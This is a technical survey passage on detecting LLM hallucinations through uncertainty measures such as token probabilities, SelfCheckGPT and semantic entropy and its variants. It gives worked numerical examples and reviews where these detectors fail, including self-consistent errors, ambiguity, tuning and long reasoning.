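Reading activations normally requires running the model oneself, so probes suit open models and companies' own systems. Some commercial interfaces provide token probabilities, but support is inconsistent. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that OpenAI's reasoning models have not returned them since o1-preview. An error message quoted in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." GPT-5.1 is a partial exception, since a user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that with reasoning switched off it returned probabilities for ordinary text but not for replies in a fixed data format.

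Google added token probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them had begun to fail on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, forum user J_Kvt also found none for Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. For many commercial models, stated confidence is therefore the only one of these scores available to outside users.

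One workaround is to have an open model read the closed model's answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains probes on the activations of four such models to detect claims that a supplied source doesn't support. The probes had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, compared with 0.418 to 0.728 for the probability of "yes" when the same models were asked directly. But the probes measure whether the source supports the answer, not how unsure the original model was. Pesaranghader and Li similarly warn that a second model used to compute entropy may know different facts and prefer different wording.

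## Measuring uncertainty from several sampled answers

If a model has learned a fact, it should give much the same answer each time it is asked about it. A program can test this by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much they differ. Some of these methods need only the text of the answers, so they also work on commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. The hard part is deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

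### Overlap between samples

The average ROUGE-L over all pairs of sampled answers, which Kuhn and colleagues call lexical similarity, is meant to be low when the model keeps changing its answer. But ROUGE-L confuses wording with meaning here just as it does when it compares an answer with a reference. Take four answers about when *Pride and Prejudice* came out:

| One answer | Another answer | ROUGE-L | Same meaning? |
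|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | It was published in 1813 | 0.33 | yes |
| It was published in 1813 | It was published in 1811 | 0.80 | no |

Suppose a model answers "1813" twice and "It was published in 1813" twice. Two of the six pairs are identical and the other four score 0.33, so the average is 0.56. A second model that gives the full sentence four times, with a different year each time, averages 0.80. The second model therefore appears more certain when measured by lexical similarity, even though it is guessing.

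### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of one main answer by comparing it with the sampled answers. This can show which sentences are doubtful, whereas lexical similarity gives one score for the whole question.

The cheapest version counts words. It pools the samples with the main answer, calculates how often each word occurs, and scores a sentence by its rarest word:

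score = the largest value of −log(count of word / total words) in the sentence.

Suppose the main answer is "It was published in 1811" and 20 samples all read "It was published in 1813". The 21 texts contain 105 words and "1811" occurs once, so the sentence scores log 105 = 4.65. If the main answer had also given 1813, every word would have occurred 21 times and the score would have been 1.61. But a main answer of "It was released in 1813" would also score 4.65, because "released" occurs only once. To fix this, *SelfCheck-Eval* adds together the probabilities of words with very similar embeddings. That should lower the score for "released", but it would also lower the score for "1811" if the embeddings of the two years are close enough.

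In another version, Manakul and colleagues replaced the word counts with an entailment model and averaged the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence. In a third, they asked ChatGPT to answer yes or no to whether each sample supports the sentence. They tested all of these on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73 per cent of the 1,908 sentences, so random guessing gives a PR-AUC of 0.73 for detecting sentences with errors.

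| Method | PR-AUC for false sentences | Correlation with human scores of whole passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 0.832 | 0.570 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 0.875 | 0.578 |
| Rarest word among 20 samples | 0.856 | 0.647 |
| Entailment model, 20 samples | 0.925 | 0.741 |
| ChatGPT, 20 samples | 0.934 | 0.783 |

Comparing meanings worked clearly better than counting words, but counting words was still about as good as using GPT-3's own probabilities, which many users can't access. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the opening paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article instead of the samples, the correlation rose to 0.859.

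### The semantic entropy algorithm

Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning before it measures how spread out they are. Farquhar and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Draw several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with one member of each existing cluster. An entailment model or a general language model tests whether each answer implies the other, given the question.
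4. If both tests succeed for some cluster, add the answer to it. Otherwise, start a new cluster. Repeat until every answer has a cluster.
5. Give each cluster a probability, either by adding up the probabilities of its answers or by counting them.
6. Calculate the entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), where the sum runs over all clusters c.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about *Pride and Prejudice*. Seven mean 1813, two mean 1811 and one means 1815. With counting, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

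entropy = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

Counting the ten wordings as ten different answers would give an entropy of log 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). The result would be the same if all ten meant 1813, so this method could not distinguish a model that rephrases one fact from a model that guesses a new year each time. Semantic entropy is 0 for the first model and 2.30 nats for the second.

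The largest possible entropy grows with the number of samples, so *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of that number. This puts the example at 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Adding up probabilities or counting answers

The counting form, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, gives every sampled answer equal weight. The likelihood-weighted form adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each cluster, then divides each sum by the total for all clusters.

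Long answers have low probabilities, so researchers often use the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities instead of their product. Suppose this mean is 0.5 for each of the seven answers that say 1813, 0.3 for each of the two that say 1811 and 0.2 for the one that says 1815. The means in the three clusters add up to 3.5, 0.6 and 0.2. Dividing these sums by their total, 4.3, gives cluster probabilities of 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.59 nats, compared with 0.80 from counting the answers in each cluster, because the model gave higher probabilities to the answers in the largest cluster.

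The formula Kuhn and colleagues published in 2023 omits this division and averages −log P over the clusters. With adjusted probabilities, a cluster can then have a "probability" of 3.5, so the 2024 version divides by the total. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also objects that the 2023 method lacked a proper theoretical basis, and derives semantic entropy from standard measures of uncertainty in classification.

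The choice between weighting and counting seems to matter little in practice. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two detected errors about equally well. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) also found that the two methods gave nearly the same entropies on average, though weighting helped when a very rare meaning appeared too often in the sample by chance. Counting has the advantage of needing only text.

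### The original experiments

Two studies established the method:

| | Kuhn and colleagues, 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT, 2.7 to 30 billion parameters | LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct, 7 to 70 billion |
| Test questions | about 8,000 each from TriviaQA and CoQA | 400 each from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, NQ-Open and SVAMP |
| Entailment test | DeBERTa, a small entailment model | GPT-3.5 |
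| Grader | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | GPT-4 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 on TriviaQA, 0.77 on CoQA | 0.790 on average |
| AUROC of entropy without clustering | 0.80 on TriviaQA, 0.75 on CoQA | 0.691 on average |

SVAMP is a set of elementary-school maths word problems. The 2023 AUROCs are for the largest OPT model. The entropies without clustering are adjusted for answer length.

Clustering added 1 to 3 points to the AUROC in 2023 but 10 points in 2024. The answers in the 2024 study were full sentences, which models can word in many more ways than a name or a date, so grouping by meaning corrected for more differences in wording. The models, datasets and graders changed too, so answer length may not explain the whole difference.

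In the 2023 study, semantic entropy also beat lexical similarity on TriviaQA. The OPT model's ten samples on that dataset formed an average of 1.89 clusters of meaning when its main answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Using the number of clusters alone as the uncertainty score gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA, where the samples usually formed one or two clusters whether the main answer was right or wrong.

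In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that normally accompany SQuAD questions, because the models made too few errors with them. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for all three model families, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe trained on graded answers. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

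Sampling settings affected the 2023 results. Low temperatures produced samples that were too similar, high temperatures produced too many bad answers, and 0.5 gave the best AUROC. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details.

Later results have been less consistent. *The Confidence Manifold*, a 2026 paper, reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat a common misconception in every sample. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. This is weak evidence against the method, because each model answered only 50 questions in each of three subject areas. Hallucination rates also differed by a factor of up to 37 between the areas, so combined results may partly reflect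 the choice of subjects.

### Meanings that ten samples miss

Ten samples may not include every meaning the model could produce. McCabe and colleagues compared the counting form with ten samples to the likelihood-weighted form with 100, and found that the ten-sample entropies were too low on average.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a small sample. One of their methods, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of species seen only once. If f₁ meanings occur once among n answers, the estimated probability that another answer would have a meaning already seen, called the coverage, is 1 − f₁/n. In the 7, 2 and 1 example, the coverage is 0.9, which suggests 3/0.9 ≈ 3.3 meanings instead of three. Chao and Shen's entropy formula, which corrects for coverage, raises the entropy estimate from 0.80 to 1.00 nats.

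The shortfall tends to be larger for questions whose answers could have many different meanings, so correcting it can change the order of the scores and therefore AUROC, which depends only on that order. McCabe and colleagues developed their own correction, which detected wrong answers better than the uncorrected forms of semantic entropy in tests with five models on four datasets. Two estimates of the number of meanings, which don't require calculating entropy, did better still.

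More distinct meanings among the sampled answers don't always indicate more errors. If a question asks for one element that a topographic map shows, a model could give ten different correct answers, which would produce the maximum entropy.

### Graph, kernel and embedding variants

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different. Some variants allow partial similarity, which suits pairs such as "1998" and "October 1998".

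Zhen Lin and colleagues proposed a graph method in 2024. Each answer is a point, and the connection between two answers has a weight w, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. McCabe and colleagues give the formula:

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph's normalised Laplacian. U acts as a count of meanings that can take fractional values. For two answers, each with a connection of weight 1 to itself, it simplifies to 2/(1 + w).

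*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) puts the similarities between answers into a matrix, called a kernel, and calculates the entropy of its eigenvalues. In the simplest case, with two answers whose similarity is s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The two methods then give these scores:

| Similarity of the two answers | Graph method: number of meanings | Kernel method: entropy in nats |
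|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the tests by McCabe and colleagues, both methods ranked above the standard forms of semantic entropy, but they are harder to inspect because they produce no list of clusters to read. The kernel method also leaves more choices to the researcher, such as how to turn similarities into a kernel.

EigenScore, from *INSIDE* (2024), uses the model's activations instead of an entailment test. It represents each sampled answer by an internal embedding and measures how widely the embeddings are spread, using the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. *INSIDE* also cuts off extreme activations while the model writes, to make it less likely to repeat the same false answer with confidence. Both steps require access to the model's internals.

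In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) keep the clusters but form them from a separate model's embeddings. They report AUROCs competitive with those of entailment-based clustering. But they tune the clustering for each model and dataset by choosing the settings with the best AUROC, which requires graded answers. Their algorithm also creates at least two clusters unless all the embeddings are practically identical, so ten paraphrases of one correct answer would normally get an entropy above zero.

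Other methods keep the entailment clusters and change the steps before or after clustering. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a method that steers the model towards answers with different meanings. Another turns the clusters into options for a multiple-choice question and uses the model's probabilities for those options.

### When clustering goes wrong

An error in clustering can change the entropy even if the samples represent the model well. In the example with ten answers:

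| Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 (correct) | 0.80 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 (one paraphrase wrongly split off) | 1.09 |
| 8, 1, 1 (one wrong year merged with 1813) | 0.64 |

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model by hand on 300 samples from each dataset. It was right 92.7 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and about 95 per cent on CoQA. When they raised the temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsense and accuracy fell to 61 per cent. At that temperature, entropy without clustering detected errors better than semantic entropy on CoQA.

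Some mistakes come from the clustering rule rather than the entailment model. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model correctly answered that BSkyB's digital service launched on 1 October 1998, but some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put them in separate clusters and flagged the correct answer. The split would have been reasonable for a question about the exact day, but the reference answer was just 1998.

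A more lenient rule requires only one answer to imply the other, as long as they don't contradict each other. It puts the year and the date together, but the result can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the samples are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates join its cluster, although they contradict each other, and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 March 1998" gets its own cluster and the entropy is 0.64. The strict rule can also depend on order when the entailment model makes mistakes, though Kuhn and colleagues saw no noticeable problem in practice.

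Long answers are harder to cluster because each may contain several claims. Under the strict rule, an extra true detail is enough to separate two answers that agree on the main point. If every sample adds a different detail, the entropy reaches its maximum even though the main point never changes. Software limits on length can cause the opposite error, putting different answers in the same cluster. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cuts each pair of answers to 100 tokens in some of its experiments. If two long answers differ only near the end, the cut may remove the difference before the entailment model compares them.

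For whole paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues scored one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the biographies into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. A claim's uncertainty score is the average semantic entropy over its six questions, with the original claim included among the answers to each question. They used the lenient rule. If more than half of the answers to a question were that the information was unknown or unavailable, they set that question's entropy to the maximum.

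Measuring uncertainty from several sampled answers detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true. Most of the errors came from the questions about the claims, which sometimes didn't address a claim's main point.

### The cost of sampling

This method requires generating ten answers to every question besides the one the user sees, then running entailment tests on them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 90 tests. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each cluster reduces this to 18 tests if all ten agree. In the 7, 2 and 1 example, it takes 22 tests if the answers arrive grouped by year, largest group first.

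With a small entailment model, these tests take little computation compared with generating the answers. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that each comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model. Using a large language model for the tests takes more computation, and so does scoring long texts. Scoring the biographies required 2,700 extra answers, or about 129 per biography. Yarin Gal, the senior researcher on the 2024 study, told the University of Oxford that the extra computation is worthwhile where reliability matters.

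Fewer than 20 samples may be enough. When Manakul and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare the texts, the correlation with human scores was 0.765 with four samples and 0.783 with 20. The word-counting method needed the most samples before its results levelled off. Kuhn and colleagues found no significant gain from using more than ten samples to compute semantic entropy on CoQA.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the number further with a Bayesian estimator. It doesn't treat the observed shares of the meanings as exact, but considers many possible distributions and gives more weight to those that fit the samples. Two other kinds of information narrow the possibilities:

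- **Answer probabilities.** If the model gave one answer a probability of 0.9, the meaning of that answer must have a probability of at least 0.9. Even one sample can therefore be informative, whereas the counting form always gives zero for a single sample.
- **The usual number of meanings.** The researchers estimated this from 200 training questions per dataset, for which they had drawn 100 answers each. This step doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers.

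The estimator averages the entropy over the remaining possibilities. It can also measure how much these entropies vary and stop sampling once the variation is small enough, so easy questions get fewer samples than hard ones.

Ciosek and colleagues tested it with three models on four datasets. These are the average AUROCs over the twelve combinations when every question gets the same number of samples:

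| Method | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian estimator | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Likelihood-weighted form, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Counting form | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The estimator's advantage is large with two samples but small with five. When the number of samples could vary between questions, it reached the same AUROC as the standard method with 59 per cent as many samples on average. But it requires token probabilities, which many commercial models no longer provide.

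## Wrong answers that uncertainty does not reveal

A model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it in every sampled answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "during the summer" when asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The Earth is closest in early January, during the northern hemisphere's winter. If the model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers.

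Word overlap catches this error because "during the summer" shares no words with the reference "in early January". It catches a repeated error whenever the reference is right and the answer's wording is different enough. The table compares the two methods on this question and on the earlier one about an element that a topographic map shows:

| Ten sampled answers | Reference | Semantic entropy | ROUGE-L of the main answer |
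|---|---|---|---|
| all "during the summer" (false) | in early January | 0, looks safe | 0, marked wrong |
| all "in early July" (false) | in early January | 0, looks safe | 0.67, marked right |
| ten different map elements (all true) | relief | 2.30, looks doubtful | 0, marked wrong unless it is "relief" |

### How often models repeat an error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

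*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in all eight samples for 82 per cent of the questions in one financial dataset. For 19 per cent of all questions, the answer was unanimous but wrong. The model got about 30 per cent of the questions wrong, so checking for disagreement between samples would have missed nearly two-thirds of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B got more questions wrong (40 per cent), but only 5 per cent of its answers were both unanimous and wrong. On a second dataset, the share of unanimous wrong answers was between 4 and 7 per cent for all three models tested.

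Larger commercial models have the same problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people independently ran GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The model was confidently wrong in every person's runs on 28 per cent of the questions, and in at least one person's runs on 50 per cent. Some of this agreement came from the model's preference for certain option positions, which wouldn't affect questions without options.

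A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in three steps:

1. They kept trivia questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and five samples.
2. They asked each question again after a short introduction. In one introduction, a child wants help with a school project. In another, a student needs only a pass mark and should guess rather than leave a blank.
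3. They counted the new wrong answers whose certainty exceeded a threshold, which they had chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible.

Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers passed the certainty threshold. Certainty meant a high probability for the first token, a large lead over the second most likely token, or low semantic entropy, and all three measures missed errors. The two introductions also tended to cause confident errors on the same questions. For Mistral on TriviaQA, 28 per cent of the questions with a confident error with at least one introduction had one with both, compared with 5 per cent for random sets of errors.

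These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Simhi and colleagues chose introductions that cause errors. The rates also exclude learned falsehoods, since the model had to answer correctly first. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls high-confidence false answers "delusions" and reports that they persist even when the model is given evidence against them.

### Detecting an error when every sample agrees

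Tan and colleagues compared detectors on two sets of wrong answers, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only errors that varied. An LLM judge graded the answers. These are the ranges of AUROC across four models and two datasets:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
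| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probes on two models | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If every wrong answer has an entropy of zero, no right answer can have a lower one, so the AUROC can be at most 0.5, with a tie in every pair. Two of the eight values are slightly above 0.5, so the entropies behind them must come from other samples or from a formula that doesn't always give zero for a single cluster, such as the 2023 version.

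The method in the last row adds a probe on a second model's activations as that model processes the answer. This helps because models rarely share these errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 per cent of the time. A second model may help less with popular misconceptions, which it could have learned too. Probes on a single model can detect some of these misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes reach an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, far above semantic entropy.

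Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, tried to separate right from wrong unanimous answers without training a probe. Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score z, called a logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

p = e^z / (sum of e^z over all tokens).

This step discards the overall level of the logits. With only two possible tokens, logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 4 and 2. Semantic energy keeps the level. It uses the same clusters as semantic entropy, but scores a cluster C from n samples as

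U = −(1/n) × (sum, over the answers in C, of each answer's average logit).

If all the samples fall into one cluster, average logits of 10 give −10 and average logits of 4 give −4. The higher value, −4, means more uncertainty, although semantic entropy is zero in both cases.

| Model and dataset | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic energy, all questions | Semantic energy, unanimous answers only |
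|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 44% | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 23% | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

CSQA is a set of factual questions in Chinese. The last three columns give AUROCs. The error rates come from the PR-AUC that Ma and colleagues report for semantic entropy on unanimous answers. Semantic entropy is the same for all of these answers, so its PR-AUC equals the share that are right, and the remainder is the error rate.

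On unanimous answers, semantic energy has an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, which is better than semantic entropy's 0.5 but still low. Ma and colleagues argue that high logits mean the model has had enough training on similar material. But adding the same number to every logit changes none of the probabilities, so ordinary training does little to directly control the logits' overall level. Whether that level is informative may therefore depend on the model, and Ma and colleagues tested only two. They compared semantic energy only with semantic entropy, so it isn't clear whether it beats P(True) on the same questions.

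### Good answers with high uncertainty

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Georgia and answers "Tbilisi" in half its samples and "Atlanta" in the other half. Both are correct, one for the country and the other for the US state. The semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for a model that lacks the answer and splits evenly between Portugal and Spain when asked where fado comes from. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls uncertainty from ambiguity aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. Semantic entropy doesn't distinguish between them. Asking about "the country of Georgia" should bring the first model's entropy close to zero, but rewording the fado question won't supply the missing fact.

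If the dataset lists only "Tbilisi" as correct, even a grader that compares meanings will mark "Atlanta" wrong, and a detector that flags that answer will seem to have caught an error.

Unambiguous questions with several right answers also raise semantic entropy, as the map example shows. P(True) may work better for these questions because it scores one answer at a time, so a model could give "relief" a high P(True) even if it often says "rivers". Harmless differences in detail can also raise semantic entropy, for instance when some samples give a full date and others only the year.

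Sometimes the samples disagree but the most common answer is still reliable. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found this in base models, which are trained to predict text and not tuned further, when they solved school maths problems step by step. The most common answer was almost always right, even when it had only a weak lead. If four of ten samples give the right answer and the other six each give a different wrong one, the entropy is 1.75 nats. A detector would rate that right answer as far riskier than a falsehood repeated ten times.

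Simhi and colleagues also found many correct answers with low certainty, although the models had previously answered the same questions correctly six times. A stricter threshold would catch more confident errors but also flag more of these answers.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually tune a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer or that score well on automatic checks. Nakkiran and colleagues tested how this tuning affects agreement between a model's answers to the same question. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence in its most common answer.

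Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how base models learn. If a model is 70 per cent confident on questions where it is right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering the probability of its most probable answers would improve its predictions, so training should close the gap. It can make this correction only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

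Training that maximises a reward doesn't encourage good calibration in the same way. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one tuned to imitate example replies were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to favour preferred replies over rejected ones.

If a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions, the answers it gives every time it is sampled should almost always be right. But calibration depends on the mix of questions, so even a model calibrated on general trivia may repeat misconceptions on TruthfulQA.

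Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed one Llama model through each stage of tuning, using 22,267 trivia questions. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column divides the confident wrong answers by all confident answers:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
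|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After imitating example replies | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident answers became about four times as common, and the share of them that were wrong roughly tripled. Length doesn't explain this, because answers stayed about three tokens long throughout. The higher error rate among confident answers matters more for detection than their greater number, because moving the threshold could offset a general rise in confidence.

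The paper also gives conflicting counts of confident errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B, with 1,768 in one table and 924 in another, though both are much higher than the base model's count. Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones. That can't hold for tuned models in general, because Farquhar and colleagues measured about 0.79 on tuned chat models. The 0.51 figure may apply only to confident answers, since Huang and colleagues describe drawing repeated samples for confident errors.

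### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages them to guess when they are unsure. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even a 1 per cent chance is better than abstaining. A model that always guesses will, on average, outscore one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

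Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would lose three points on average by answering, so it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence beside them.

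"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the errors to pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Tuning could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but grading that rewards guesses discourages abstaining.

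*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes the same argument about benchmarks and adds that rewarding long, confident replies makes the problem worse. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning, where a confident wrong guess often earns the same reward as an abstention. It proposes an extra reward when right answers agree with the model's other samples and wrong answers disagree with them. If this works, the remaining errors should be easier to detect by sampling.

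The incentive to guess explains why a model answers instead of abstaining, but not why it gives the same wrong answer every time. If a model guesses a new birthday on each run, semantic entropy can detect it. Right-or-wrong grading alone also cannot explain the results of Huang and colleagues, because confident errors had already increased about tenfold during training on example replies and preferences, before the reinforcement learning stage.

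### Long reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For a question x, the overall probability of an answer a depends on every chain r that the model might write:

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r).

Suppose half of a model's reasoning chains conclude "Portugal" and half conclude "Spain", and after each chain the model writes that conclusion as its answer with a probability of 0.99. Each answer's overall probability is only about 0.5. The probability of the final answer's tokens is much higher because it measures how closely the answer follows the reasoning, not whether the reasoning was sound.

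*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this effect in models that process images as well as text. Reasoning usually improved accuracy but made perplexity and other scores based on the answer's tokens less useful. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), the entropy of the answer detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.899 in a version of Qwen3-VL 8B without reasoning, but only 0.492 in the version with it. Using the entropy of the reasoning instead raised the AUROC only to 0.647.

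Sampling a new chain each time would expose the split between Portugal and Spain. But it works less well if the chains lead to the same error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights, then measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. If a problem has n wrong samples and n_a of them give answer a, the chance is

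C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If three of four wrong samples give the same answer, C is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of maths problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA.

Reasoning also reduced the models' errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent, averaged over the ten comparisons. Users would see fewer errors, but resampling would be less likely to reveal each remaining one. Althoubi tested only maths and multiple-choice questions, so the effect on recalling facts may differ.

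Comparing the reasoning chains as well as the answers may help detect wrong answers. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a case where nearly all the sampled answers are "New York City", but the reasoning behind them differs and often includes unsupported claims. The proposed method assesses how much the chains vary and how well they support the answer.

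When Cheng and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step, the detectors' AUROC fell in 440 of 768 set-ups, or 57 per cent. For the seven detectors with separate results, it fell more often when answers were graded by text matching (66 per cent of set-ups) than when they were graded by meaning (53 per cent). The difference was clearest for perplexity, whose AUROC fell in 41 of 48 set-ups under text matching and 23 of 48 under grading by meaning.

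AUROC also fell on multiple-choice questions, where differences in wording are not a problem. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 81 to 92 per cent but lowered the AUROC of its answer probabilities from 0.80 to 0.76.

### Long answers

A single uncertainty score becomes less informative as an answer gets longer. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of such biographies would contain at least one error, but a score for the whole text doesn't show which claims are wrong.

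Averaging token probabilities also mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Huang and colleagues tested a version of Mistral 7B that was trained on example conversations and answered in sentences. It made only 13 errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95, while the base model, which gave shorter answers, made 186. With a threshold of 0.80, it made 1,473 errors and the base model made 1,341. The conversational version had so few errors at the higher threshold largely because words such as "the" and "official" lowered its average probabilities.

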